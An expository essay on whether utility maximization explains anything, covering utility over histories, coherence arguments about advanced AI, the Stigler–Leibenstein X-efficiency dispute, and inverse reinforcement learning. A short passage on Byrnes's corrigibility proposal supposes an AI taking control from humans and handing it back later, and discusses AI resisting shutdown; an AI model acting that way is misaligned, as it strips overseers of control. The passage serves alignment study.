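An agent that follows π always gets a history with utility 1, however chance events turn out, so its expected utility is 1. If it instead followed a policy that departs from π with probability p, it would get utility 1 with probability 1 − p and utility 0 with probability p. Its expected utility would then be 1 − p, which is never more than 1. Following π therefore maximizes the agent's expected utility, and the proof works for every π.

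Without chance events, the function gives 1 to the history that occurs and 0 to every other. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* states nearly the same result, that whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates its actual history above all others.

Suppose that on each of three days Ana bakes bread, buys it or goes without. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible histories. If she bakes on Monday, buys on Tuesday and goes without on Wednesday, we assign a utility of 1 to that history and 0 to the other 26. If she had done anything else, we would have assigned the 1 to that history instead. We also can't use this method to predict what she will do on Thursday, because we have to know what she will do before we can write down the function.

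This takes folding in as far as it can go. In the additive formula, Ana's loaf had a value of 8 however she got it, and the method term adjusted the total. In the function over histories, the loaf has no value of its own, and all that counts is whether Ana did what she did. Such a function needn't describe anything she cares about, since an observer could construct one even for somebody asleep.

### Histories in the argument about AI

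Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this result in 2018 against an argument about advanced AI. The argument's premise is that an agent does best by its own standards if it assigns consistent values to things and maximizes their expected sum. Arguments for this premise are called coherence arguments. The conclusion is that advanced AI will tend to pursue goals, that is, to consistently make certain outcomes more likely, and that this would be dangerous if its goals differed from ours.

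Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs Shah's objection with a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature maximizes expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to whichever twitch it makes in each situation and 0 to anything else. Its behavior would also fit a preference for the whole universe to unfold exactly as it does, or indifference between all outcomes. So maximizing expected utility isn't enough to show that an agent pursues goals in any ordinary sense.

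Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, uses the result to show how much an observer assumes when he calls behaviour self-defeating. In an example he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a restaurant customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then a cent to swap back, and so on. If the customer cares which pizza he ends up with, he is wasting money. But he may not care about pizza and may be paying for the fun of making the waiter run to the kitchen.

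Byrnes also suggests using such preferences to make an AI corrigible, which means that it lets people switch it off or change its goals, without resisting them or trying to persuade them to do it. He doubts that preferences about future states alone can achieve this, because an AI that wanted people to end up in control could take control now and hand it back later. He suggests that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips should also rate each plan by how well it fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control", and choose one that does well on both. The rating for human control is in effect a method term. It isn't vacuous, because it counts against plans that the AI might otherwise choose, though Byrnes leaves open how an AI would apply the idea in unfamiliar situations. So a particular preference over histories can exclude a great deal, even though a theory that allows every such preference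 excludes nothing.

Grace accepts that any behaviour *could* be coherent, but thinks coherence still affects what we should expect. Shah's objection concerns logical possibility, and Grace thinks we should ask about probability. Ana could always have wanted exactly the sequence of baking, buying and going without, but very few people have preferences like that, and many like fresh bread and dislike spending money. If we learn that Ana acts consistently on her preferences, we should expect more orderly behaviour from her, even though we can't rule anything out.

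Grace also distinguishes being coherent from looking coherent to an observer. Two couples sit in cars parked in their driveways. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car moves, but we expect the couple in conflict to settle it eventually and drive off. Similarly, the twitching creature may have preferences that its twitching doesn't serve, and if it can notice this and change, it has reason to do so. An outsider can still construct a utility function that fits the twitches, but the creature's behavior would still conflict with its preferences.

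In another of her examples, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then saves $1 by giving up all but evening use. It now pays $6 for evening access only, which is more than it paid at the start. An observer could say that it likes agreeing to things. But if it in fact wants a good membership and to save money, and weighs these wants differently from one comparison to the next, it has reason to make the weights consistent.

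This is a good answer to the claim that coherence never matters, but it relies on facts about what happens inside the agent, which an observer who defines preferences by behaviour doesn't have. Grace doesn't claim that the pressure towards coherence is strong. She notes that humans remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, and that the arguments may not apply to a creature that has nothing like preferences.

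### The use of a claim that can't be false

Some economists and philosophers would accept that no behaviour could refute the claim but deny that this makes it useless. The Austrian School economist Ludwig von Mises held that we know without testing that people act purposefully, and that economists can deduce a good deal from this. Lester (2022), in *Adversus "Adversus Homo Economicus"*, defends the similar view that a person always attempts whatever he most wants at the time, in the circumstances as he sees them. The want can be selfish or altruistic, and the attempt can fail. Lester calls this an *a priori* interpretation of utility maximization and says that it "is not trivial".

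Weakness of will looks like a counterexample, as when a smoker lights a cigarette while believing that he'd do better to stop. Lester replies that the smoker has a desire to smoke and a second desire to resist it, and acts on whichever is stronger, so if he smokes, the desire to smoke was stronger. Lester allows that people can ask others to restrain them later, even a moment later, but denies that anyone can, at the same time, most want to smoke and think it best overall not to. He concedes that no strict contradiction follows if a critic insists on distinguishing what we most want from what we think best.

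The explanation fits equally well if the smoker throws the cigarette away, because then his desire to resist was the stronger one. Unless we can measure the strength of the desires separately, saying that he acted on the stronger one adds nothing to saying what he did. Lester also draws political conclusions, arguing that if people have this core rationality, they are better, though fallible, judges of their own welfare, and we should usually reason with them rather than coerce them. That may be good policy, but his principle is as true of someone who gives his savings to a swindler as of a careful investor, so it can't show that either is a good judge of his welfare. Lester would need evidence about how well people judge.

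The framework can still organise an inquiry. If Ana stops baking, we can use it to ask whether flour has become more expensive, whether she has found out that the shop sells bread, or whether kneading has begun to hurt her wrists. The explanation comes from the answers. Double-entry bookkeeping is useful in a similar way. A correctly kept ledger balances whether the business makes a profit or a loss, but checking the balance helps the bookkeeper notice a missing payment.

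George Stigler and Gary Becker defended a more demanding version in 1977, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain differences in behaviour by prices and incomes. One of their cases is a person who listens to more and more good music. They argue that her taste has stayed the same, but listening has made her better at getting enjoyment out of music, so she now gets more from each hour of it.

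Suppose Ana bakes more often after a year of practice. Someone who can change her method term at will has nothing further to explain. Someone who holds it fixed must look for a fall in the cost of baking, and can time her to see whether she has become faster. If she is no faster and wastes as much flour as before, that is evidence against this explanation, though a defender could still claim that practice had improved some skill that nobody can measure. The original claim was irrefutable because tastes could be adjusted after the fact, and Stigler and Becker's approach is informative because it gives up that freedom.

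### A term fixed in advance

The same restriction keeps a method term from being empty. Let g be how much more baking costs Ana than buying, in money and time, and let k = t(bake) − t(buy) be the difference between her method terms. If k stays the same from one choice to the next, she bakes whenever g is below k and buys whenever g is above it. At g = k she may do either.

Suppose she bakes on a day when g is 4, so k is at least 4. On another day g is only 2 and she buys, so k is at most 2. No constant method term fits both choices. But her earlier choices, baking at an extra cost of 4 and buying at an extra cost of 6, fit any k between 4 and 6.

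We can also count how many patterns of choice a constant term rules out. If Ana faces five different values of g, once each, she can respond in 2⁵ = 32 ways. A constant k allows only the six patterns in which she bakes up to some value of g and buys above it. With ten values of g, it allows 11 patterns out of 1,024. If k can change with each choice, it allows every pattern. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would fit a constant k about 19 per cent of the time with five values and about 1 per cent of the time with ten, so a fit across ten values is much better evidence that a stable term explains the choices.

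A defender can answer the failure at 4 and 2 by noting that Ana baked on a Sunday and bought on a Wednesday. Perhaps she enjoys kneading when she has the day to herself. This suggestion is reasonable, and we can test it. It makes k at least 4 on Sundays and at most 2 on Wednesdays, so when baking costs 3 more than buying, she should bake on a Sunday and buy on a Wednesday. A theory with a separate constant for each day is looser than one with a single constant, but it is far from empty, because with five prices on each of the two days it allows only 6 × 6 = 36 of the 1,024 possible patterns.

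Grace describes a similar case, in which a creature values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. She says that this creature isn't incoherent and has no obvious reason of its own to change. So consistency alone doesn't require Ana to feel the same about baking every day. An observer who assumes that she does is adding a claim about her, which her choices may show to be false. If he replaces that assumption with a term for Sundays, then one for rainy Sundays, then one for rainy Sundays after her sister has called, he will eventually have a separate term for every occasion, which is no better than the utility function that gives 1 to whatever she does.

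The term needn't be a fixed sum, as long as a fixed rule determines it. The discount of about 40 per cent in the experiment on mental effort is such a rule, and it implies that the harder task should take about $1.20 off a $3 offer. If it took off $2.50, the rule would be wrong.

Once we fix the term, Ana's behaviour can count against it, though habit or a misread price could still mislead an observer. This fits Piper's conclusion that the theory can avoid being empty only by giving up its claim to cover all behaviour. The LessWrong commenter's term isn't fixed in advance, because it is "just large enough" to account for the choice already made. To make it a claim about Ana, the commenter would have to say how large it is before she sees the next price.

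## Waste in firms: the dispute over X-efficiency

Economists have argued over whether to make the same move for firms. In *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966), Harvey Leibenstein argued that firms routinely get less out of their workers, machines and materials than they could. Ten years later, George Stigler replied that the people in those firms were also producing leisure and an easy life, and that Leibenstein had not counted these products.

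Economists at the time mostly studied allocative efficiency, which means putting resources to the uses people value most. When a monopolist charges too much, for example, the economy produces too little of his product and too much of everything else. But the standard theory assumed that every firm was technically efficient, meaning that it produced as much as its inputs allowed. Leibenstein called a firm's shortfall from that level "X-inefficiency" when it had causes other than misallocation. He thought motivation was a major cause but not the only one, so he didn't name the shortfall after it.

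### Small losses and large ones

Leibenstein first collected estimates of what misallocation costs. Monopoly in the United States cost 0.07 per cent of national product according to one study and 0.01 per cent according to another. Tariffs cost Germany 0.18 per cent, and the largest possible gain to Britain from joining a free trade area was 1 per cent. The only large estimate, 9 to 15 per cent for Chile, was based on deliberately extreme assumptions and no actual data.

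We can see why the losses are small from a formula. Let s be the share of national output that comes from monopolies, p the proportion by which their prices exceed competitive prices, and e the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. The loss, as a share of national output, is then roughly

½ × s × e × p².

With s = 0.5, e = 1.5 and p = 0.2, the loss is 1.5 per cent. Leibenstein considered all three values enormous. He reported that monopoly prices were on average only about 8 per cent above competitive ones, which reduces the loss to 0.24 per cent. Because p is squared, moderate price distortions cause only small losses.

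The loss from waste inside firms is proportional to the waste, not to its square. If costs are higher than necessary by a proportion c in a share s of the economy, the loss is s × c. Leibenstein supposed that a third of industries were monopolies and asked whether a lack of competition might raise their costs by 0.3 per cent. Even that small increase would waste 0.1 per cent of national income, as much as many estimates of the loss from misallocation.

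His evidence suggested that the waste was far larger. The International Labour Organization had sent teams to factories, mostly in Asia, to rearrange the machines, improve the handling of materials, change working methods or introduce payment by results. These changes needed no additional capital. Some of the results were:

| Operation | Rise in output per worker | Fall in labour cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
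| One operation in Indian engineering firms | 500% | 83% |
| Moulding railway brake shoes, Burma | 100% | 50% |
| Refrigerator assembly, Israel | 75% | 43% |
| Radio assembly, Indonesia | 40% | 29% |
| Furniture, Malaya | 10% | 9% |
| Cigarettes, Thailand | 5% | 5% |

These figures measure labour saved in individual workshops, so they aren't directly comparable with the losses from misallocation, which are measured as a percentage of a country's income. Leibenstein admitted that the factories might be untypical and that some changes involved extra inputs. But the gap is so wide that it would remain even after substantial corrections. Frantz (2018), in *Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency*, cites a later estimate that X-inefficiency costs perhaps 4 per cent of GDP, which is 40 to 400 times the usual estimates for misallocation.

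In some of Leibenstein's cases, the waste looks like a result of ignorance. Two oil refineries in Egypt stood less than half a mile apart, and for many years workers in one produced nearly twice as much as workers in the other. When new managers took over the worse refinery, it began to improve quickly with the same workforce.

Other cases don't fit that explanation. Teams that went back to factories in India and Pakistan after a year or more found that some had returned to their old methods. Managers also failed to extend a successful technique from one part of a plant to the rest, even when this would have been easy. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1982), Leibenstein recalled reports of managers who heard about "apparently costless improvements" and never introduced them. These improvements may have only seemed costless because a change that costs the firm nothing can still lead to a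 quarrel between the manager and his foremen.

### Stigler's reply

In *The Xistence of X-Efficiency* (1976), Stigler argued that nobody tries to maximize the output of a single thing. A farmer who grows corn also wants leisure and good health. If somebody persuades him to work harder, he harvests more corn but has less leisure. Stigler would call this a change in what the farmer produces rather than a gain in efficiency.

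Suppose a factory owner could save $10,000 a year by supervising her foremen closely, but would give up $12,000 a year to avoid doing so. An accountant who counts only production costs will record $10,000 of waste, but close supervision would leave the owner $2,000 worse off by her own values. In the notation we used for Ana, the owner's method terms are 12,000 higher for lax supervision, which outweighs its extra resource cost of 10,000.

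Stigler still had to explain why firms with similar inputs differ so much in output. He attributed the difference in productivity between two farmers to one having more of something, such as technical knowledge. On this view, each farmer does as well as he can with what he has. *Waste* (Koskela, Ballard and Bølviken, 2023) quotes Stigler as saying that in neoclassical economics "the producer is always at a production frontier", though one producer's frontier may lie above another's.

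Stigler did allow that waste can occur when people act on predictions that turn out wrong, or when they aren't maximizing anything. He thought the first kind of waste, which is error, wouldn't become a useful concept "until we have a theory of error". Studying the second kind would require a theory of people who don't maximize, which he considered a leap into the unknown.

Koskela and colleagues, who write about production management, object that Stigler gave no evidence that such waste is small. They also point out that he discusses only decisions, although a good decision can still lead to waste when people carry it out, for example because a production process varies from day to day. Their best objection is that his way of explaining differences between firms doesn't identify the cause. If a factory turns out defective goods, the cause could be the materials, the workers, the machines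 or a lack of knowledge, and an economist who sees only what goes into the factory and what comes out can't tell which. The economist can still name one of them as the scarce input, but this is no more informative than adding a method term to Ana's utility function after she has baked.

Stigler's reply is stronger on effort, and Leibenstein had practically made the same point himself. He wrote in his conclusion that where competition is weak, many people will trade "the disutility of greater effort" for less pressure and better relations with their colleagues. Where competition is strong, they have to give up more to make this trade, and they make it less often. These people are choosing ease, and choosing less of it when they must give up more to get it, which a utility function can easily represent.

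But counting ease as a product doesn't show that nobody could have done better. In *Microeconomics and the X-Efficiency Theory* (1980), Leibenstein retells a story from a biography of Eleanor Dulles, who worked in a New York hairnet factory around 1920. She persuaded the manager to adopt a scheme that would raise the women workers' wages by 30 to 40 per cent if they increased production by 50 per cent. They became very interested in their work, and the good workers soon earned $16 a week or more.

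Under this scheme the factory pays about 7 to 13 per cent less in wages for each hairnet. The women work harder, but for more money, and they seem to have liked the bargain. If so, both sides were worse off under the old arrangement, even counting the women's ease at its full value to them. A defender of Stigler would have to find a further cost, such as the trouble of devising the scheme, but Dulles apparently devised it without much difficulty. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that a defender must establish both that somebody enjoyed the slack and that no bargain would have left everyone concerned better off.

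### Incomplete contracts and inertia

Leibenstein's answer, *X-Inefficiency Xists* (1978), argues that X-inefficiency comes from incomplete contracts, discretion over effort, and behaviour that doesn't maximize, and not just from ignorance and mistakes.

He explains them in a chapter of *Time, Uncertainty, and Disequilibrium*, a collection of papers on themes from the Austrian School. An employment contract usually specifies the pay quite precisely but the work only loosely. Employees therefore have to interpret their jobs, choosing which activities to do, how fast, how well and in what order. Some of these choices would minimize the firm's costs, but an employee has no particular reason to make them, because her interests differ from the owner's.

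None of this contradicts Stigler's claim that individuals maximize utility. Everyone in a firm can choose what is best for herself while the firm pays more than it needs to. But this makes it harder to say that the firm's method was efficient relative to values, because we then have to ask whose values. In the earlier example, the owner lost the $10,000 and enjoyed the quiet life. If a hired manager enjoys the quiet life and the shareholders lose the money, we can't enter both in one person's utility function. The manager might let the shareholders lose $10,000 to avoid the same quarrel, even if avoiding it were worth only $500 to him.

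Leibenstein's third source is a real disagreement with Stigler, but his account of it is less clear than he makes it sound. He says that people face an "inertial cost" when they change how they work, so someone may keep working the same way even though another way would suit her better. By his definition, a person who maximizes would have no inertial cost. But anyone inclined to count costs in the utility function will count this one too, and then someone who keeps working the same way because of it is maximizing.

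We can at least distinguish inertia from a lasting dislike of the new method. An inertial cost falls on someone only when she changes. If somebody else moves her to the better routine, she has no reason to go back, and would incur the cost again if she did. An employee who dislikes the new routine will return to the old one when nobody stops her. The Indian and Pakistani factories did return to their old methods, so the cost of changing can't be the whole explanation. The new methods must have had some continuing drawback for the people who had to keep them up, or else have needed attention that nobody gave them. Leibenstein calls the second possibility "organizational entropy", meaning that coordination in a firm decays unless managers keep working at it, which is a continuing cost to them.

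### How much of the dispute was about words

The historian of economics Craig Freedman concludes in *The xistence of definitional economics* (2002) that Stigler and Leibenstein largely talked at cross purposes, because they had conflicting agendas and couldn't agree on definitions. This explains their disagreement about effort well. If a manager went home at three o'clock, they could agree about what he gained and what the firm lost, and still disagree about whether to call the loss waste.

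Freedman (2020), in *George Stigler*, describes Stigler's strategy towards opponents as "eradication, rather than engagement". Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, thinks Leibenstein's response was well reasoned but that Stigler's "brilliance and bluster" mostly won over the profession.

Better definitions wouldn't have settled everything, though. Whether the managers knew about the better methods is a factual question, and so is whether the women in the hairnet factory would have accepted Dulles's scheme a year earlier.

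Many economists went on measuring X-inefficiency regardless. They usually take a set of similar firms, estimate the most a firm could produce from given inputs, and score each firm by how close it comes. A score of 0.8 means the firm could have made the same output with 20 per cent less of its inputs. Frantz counts about 300 such studies and puts the average score at about 0.8. Scores often rise when competition increases. During deregulation, the average score rose from 0.53 in 1985 to 0.79 in 1995 for Spanish banks, and from 0.62 in 1993 to 0.90 in 2005 for Greek banks.

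Frantz reports that researchers take such increases as proof of Leibenstein's theory that pressure makes firms more efficient. But Stigler could have predicted them too. When competition increases, a banker loses more by taking it easy, and so will do it less. The scores can't show which explanation is right, because they include a bank's loans and deposits but not its employees' leisure at work. Frantz himself notes that researchers rarely tested the psychological causes.

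Button and Weyman-Jones (1994), in *X-Efficiency and Technical Efficiency*, acknowledge that one can always say the observer has failed to see what the firm is maximizing. They reject this "easy escape route" because so many studies have found substantial inefficiency. But if every study omits the same product, their number doesn't correct the omission. It would be more useful to change one thing in some firms and see whether the waste disappears.

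### Looms near Mumbai

Nicholas Bloom and four colleagues ran an experiment with large textile firms in India, reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). They gave a random group of plants several months of free advice from management consultants, while the control plants received only a short diagnosis of their problems. The advice covered routine matters such as recording defects, maintaining looms and tracking yarn stocks. In the plants that adopted the practices, productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year, and within three years the firms that received the advice had opened more plants.

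Bloom and colleagues asked why firms hadn't already adopted such profitable practices, and concluded that the main reason was lack of information. Some owners hadn't heard of a practice, and others didn't believe it would help them. This is a poor case for a method term, since an owner can't dislike a way of recording defects that she has never heard of. Stigler could still say that each firm was on its own frontier, given how much its owner knew, but that only redescribes her ignorance as a small supply of knowledge. His explanation would be better if she had known roughly what the information was worth and decided it wasn't worth buying.

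Four of the researchers returned about nine years after the experiment and reported what they found in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used many more than the control plants. Practices had often spread to other plants within the same firm, but seldom from one firm to another. When the researchers asked why practices had been dropped, two of the most common answers were that the manager had left and that the directors didn't have enough time.

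Ignorance seems to explain most of the waste at the start, but it explains less of what happened later, because a firm that has used a practice successfully knows about it, unless the knowledge left with the manager. Lack of directors' time is a cost, and it may have been large enough to justify giving up some of the practices. The directors may also have let them lapse without weighing the matter, and we can't tell which from their answers. Both ignorance and cost probably kept these firms from producing as much as they could, with cost becoming more important over time.

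If the owners had disliked the whole style of management from the beginning, we would expect them to have abandoned nearly all of it once the consultants left, but they kept half.

### Footballs in Sialkot

In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), David Atkin and colleagues report a different obstacle in Sialkot, a Pakistani city that produces a large share of the world's hand-stitched footballs. They designed a new cutting die to get more panels out of each sheet of artificial leather and gave it to a random group of firms. Almost all of these firms stood to gain from it, but after 15 months very few were using it.

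The researchers suspected that the workers were the reason. Most firms paid their cutters by the piece, so a cutter earned nothing extra by saving material, and the new die would have cut his pay because it slowed him down at first. Workers therefore resisted it, and some told their employers that it didn't work well.

To test this explanation, Atkin and colleagues ran a second experiment with the firms that had received the die. In a random half of them, they offered one cutter and one printer about a month's earnings each if they could show, in front of the owner, that they knew how to use the new technology. This was a small sum for a firm, but significantly more firms then adopted the die.

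Material was wasted because the cutters sensibly avoided a real cost to themselves, and because the owners didn't know what the new die was worth, partly because their workers had misled them. Someone who treated "the firm" as a single agent would conclude that it mildly disliked the die, even if no owner had anything against it.

The result also bears on Stigler's argument about leisure. Overcoming the cutters' resistance did cost money, as his theory requires, and the second experiment included a bonus to cover this. But the bonus was small compared with what the owners could expect to save over the following years. An owner who understood the situation could have paid it himself and left both sides better off, just as in the hairnet factory. The payment may have worked partly by informing owners, who watched a worker use the die successfully, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement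 came from compensating the workers and how much from correcting the owners' beliefs.

### When every economy is efficient

One could answer that the bargain in Sialkot also had costs. The owner would have had to find out that his cutters were misleading him, work out a suitable bonus and persuade them that he would pay it. Economists call these transaction costs, which include whatever people spend on finding each other, negotiating, and making sure that everyone keeps to the agreement.

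In *The Pointless Pareto* (1991), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi applied this reasoning to whole economies. Economists call an arrangement Pareto optimal if no change could make someone better off without making anyone worse off. If such a change is possible but people haven't made it, something must have stopped them, perhaps the difficulty of negotiating or not having thought of it. Calabresi argued that these obstacles are as real as the cost of steel or labour. If we count them, the change wasn't worth making, and the existing arrangement was already optimal. This holds for every arrangement at every moment, so we learn nothing about an arrangement from hearing that it is Pareto optimal.

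Calabresi still thought that things can improve, because people can discover ways of organising them that make new outcomes possible. He also thought that most changes leave somebody worse off, and that we can't judge them without deciding who ought to gain and who ought to lose.

We can still compare arrangements, because transaction costs depend on the arrangement. Suppose a factory's smoke does $10 of damage to each of 100 neighbours, $1,000 in all. A filter would cost $400, and organising and negotiating would cost the neighbours $700. If the law lets the factory pollute, the neighbours won't buy it a filter, because they would spend $1,100 to avoid $1,000 of damage. If the law lets any neighbour stop the smoke, the factory installs the filter for $400 and nobody needs to negotiate. People do the best they can under each law, given their costs, but the total cost is $1,000 under the first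 and $400 under the second.

A determined defender will say that changing the law also costs money, and that keeping the first law is efficient if the change costs more than $600. That may be a good reason for this town to keep its law, but a new town choosing between the two laws can still use the comparison.

Buchanan argues in *Everything Is Both Efficient and Inefficient as a Matter of Economics* that a market's outcome is efficient if we take all current laws and policies as given, and inefficient if we allow even one to change. He infers that efficiency ultimately means nothing. The smoke example supports the weaker conclusion that a claim about efficiency is incomplete until we know what the speaker is holding fixed.

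The comparison also relies on adding up different people's gains and losses. Under the second law the neighbours are $1,000 better off and the factory is $400 worse off, and some economists deny that we can subtract one from the other. Egger takes this position in another chapter of *Time, Uncertainty, and Disequilibrium*. He imagines a robber who demands $5,000 at gunpoint. The victim can hand over the money, fight, run or yell, and will choose whichever seems best. If efficiency depends only on the victim's view of costs and benefits, whatever he does is efficient, and so is every action under every system of rights. Egger concludes that we can't use efficiency in this sense to rank a system that permits robbery against one that forbids it. He thinks we need an outside standard, which he would take from ethics. An economist who adds up dollars also has an outside standard, but he has to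 defend the assumption that a dollar counts equally whoever loses it.

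## Telling a cost from a mistake

In the India and Sialkot experiments, researchers could tell ignorance from dislike because they changed something in a random group of firms and compared them with the rest. An observer who only sees Ana bake can't make that comparison. We have mostly explained her choice by saying that she likes baking, but she may have misjudged what it costs her.

Suppose a neighbour would pay Ana 2 an hour for bookkeeping, and she has no better use for her time. Buying a loaf takes half an hour and 2 in money, so it costs her 3. Baking takes three hours and 1 in flour and fuel, so it costs her 7. But Ana believes she could earn only 0.2 an hour. She therefore calculates that buying costs 2.1 and baking costs 1.6, and she bakes to save money. She would do the same if she valued her time at anything below 0.4 an hour.

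Ana's loaf is therefore consistent with method terms that differ by at least 4, and also with no method terms at all. A friend should leave Ana alone if she enjoys baking, but should tell her about the bookkeeping if she bakes to save money.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They study inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what someone wants from what she does. They ask how much the program can infer if she may be irrational in unknown ways.

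They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation according to how much she wants it, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her reasoning, including her biases and blunders. Its output is her policy π. A planner and a reward are compatible with her behaviour if

p(R) = π.

The observer sees the agent's policy π and wants to know her reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann make his task as easy as they can by assuming he knows what she would do in every situation, so he has nothing more to learn by watching her.

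Even so, every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any reward function R and policy π, a planner p that ignores its input and always returns π gives p(R) = π. For example, Ana might want only a yacht but have a planner that makes her bake regardless of what she wants.

Suppose that the true Ana likes bread, dislikes spending and undervalues her time. These pairs produce exactly the same behaviour:

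| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ana does in each situation, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ana does in each situation, 0 for anything else |
| Ignores the reward and does what Ana does | 0 for everything |
| Ana's own planner, applied to the opposite of the reward it receives | The opposite of Ana's reward |

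The top row combines a perfect planner with a reward much like the utility function that gave 1 to whatever the agent did. In the bottom row, Ana hates bread and loves spending money, but she is so consistently wrong about how to get what she wants that she acts like someone with the opposite tastes. We can construct such a pair for anyone by letting −p be the planner that reverses a reward and then applies p to it, so that −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

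This would be a serious problem for anyone acting on Ana's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues about a helper who knows nothing about the true reward. Whatever he does, under some reward function he falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

The pairs in the table look contrived, and we would normally prefer a simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. Their argument runs as follows:

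1. We can compute π from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself.
2. We can turn a program for π into a program for any of the top three pairs by adding a few lines.
3. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so Ana's true pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

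Suppose the shortest program for Ana's behaviour is 10,000 bits long. A contrived pair adds 100 bits, and a pair that correctly separates her wants from her errors adds 500. A standard way to favour simplicity is to halve a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit. The contrived pair then starts with 2⁴⁰⁰ times the weight of the correct pair, and observing Ana can't reduce that ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

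Those 500 bits are the less certain part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the contrived ones, but they don't prove it. They point out that the true pair must specify the size of each bias as well as its existence. In one experiment, people who had just looked at the last digits of their social security numbers let those digits affect what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of what people want and how they err has to account for such details. They also note that judgments of what is rational differ between cultures, and even within one person over time. This makes the conjecture plausible, but step 4 doesn't depend on it. Even if the true pair were very simple, its opposite would be about as simple.

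The argument depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true pair has a one-character name, but they would have to know the pair already. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity, including ones that count running time, and find that these don't help much. Requiring the planner to be simple doesn't exclude the top two pairs, and requiring the reward to be simple doesn't exclude the third.

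Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that he can't derive these from behaviour alone. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and the two infer from this that we share such assumptions, though the assumptions we share could still be wrong.

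An observer may also have information beyond an agent's behaviour. In their example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confident play that his hand is better. If we could see in her reasoning that she was calculating the odds from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. With a human Alice, though, we would first have to work out which brain activity represented the cards.

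### When we know how she plans

Later work mostly assumes a particular planner and asks how much of the reward it can then recover. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard answer for an agent who plans well apart from a known kind of randomness. However much data we have, her behaviour is the same if we replace her reward r(s, a) for taking action a in situation s by

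r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)],

where s′ is the next situation, β is the discount on later rewards, E is the expected value, and Φ can be any bounded function of the situation.

For example, if we ignore discounting (β = 1) and set Φ to −3 when there is dough on Ana's table and 0 otherwise, kneading earns her 3 more than before, and whatever she does next with the dough earns her 3 less. Her choices don't change, so we can't tell whether she enjoys kneading and dislikes waiting for the oven, or has no feelings about either. The difference between her totals for baking and buying also stays the same if both methods start and end in the same situation.

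Economists usually deal with this by fixing the reward of one action in advance. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a study of people reading serialised fiction, in which the researchers assumed that giving up on a story was worth 0. We made a similar assumption earlier when we set the method term for the neighbour's delivery of a loaf to 0.

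Rawat and Rust also describe a formula that people have read both as a theory of tastes and as a theory of mistakes. It makes the probability of an option depend on how much better or worse it is than the alternatives. For Ana, it is

P(bake) = 1 / (1 + e^((U(buy) − U(bake))/σ)),

where σ is the amount of randomness. If buying is worth 5, baking is worth 1 and σ = 2, she bakes about 12 per cent of the time. Economists usually explain those days by moods that Ana knows about and the observer doesn't, so that she always does what she most wants. Some work in machine learning treats them as errors. How often she bakes can't tell us which is right. A sequence of choices might, because someone who knows that her moods vary has a reason to keep flour in the house, and someone who merely slips doesn't.

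*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models each choice as the joint product of two mental systems, only one of which deliberates. With strong enough assumptions, an analyst can recover the deliberate ranking from how a third option changes the relative chances of choosing two others. The option a person chooses most often may not be the one she ranks highest.

But an analyst who assumes the wrong decision model still gets a definite reward function, which may not be the agent's own, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out. If he assumes that Ana knows what her time is worth, he will conclude that she likes baking, whether or not she does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much ambiguity several common models leave about the reward function and which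 errors in those models are harmless. It concludes that we can't realistically eliminate either the ambiguity or the errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### Bets that reveal beliefs

Economists face the same problem when they ask whether a policy makes people better off. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) propose inferring both people's preferences and their mistakes from their behaviour. They make a weak assumption about preferences that lets an observer infer beliefs from bets, then compare those beliefs with the facts. If the two differ, they look for a theory of the mistake that also explains choices in other settings.

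Suppose a fair coin has come up heads six times in a row. Fiona can bet on tails, which pays $1 with probability 0.45 if the next flip is tails, or on heads, which pays $1 with probability 0.55 if it is heads. Heads gives her the better chance of winning, 27.5 per cent against 22.5 per cent, but she bets on tails. After six tails she would bet on heads at equally poor odds. Köszegi and Rabin think it much more sensible to say that she believes in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is "due" after a run of heads, than that she enjoys betting against streaks.

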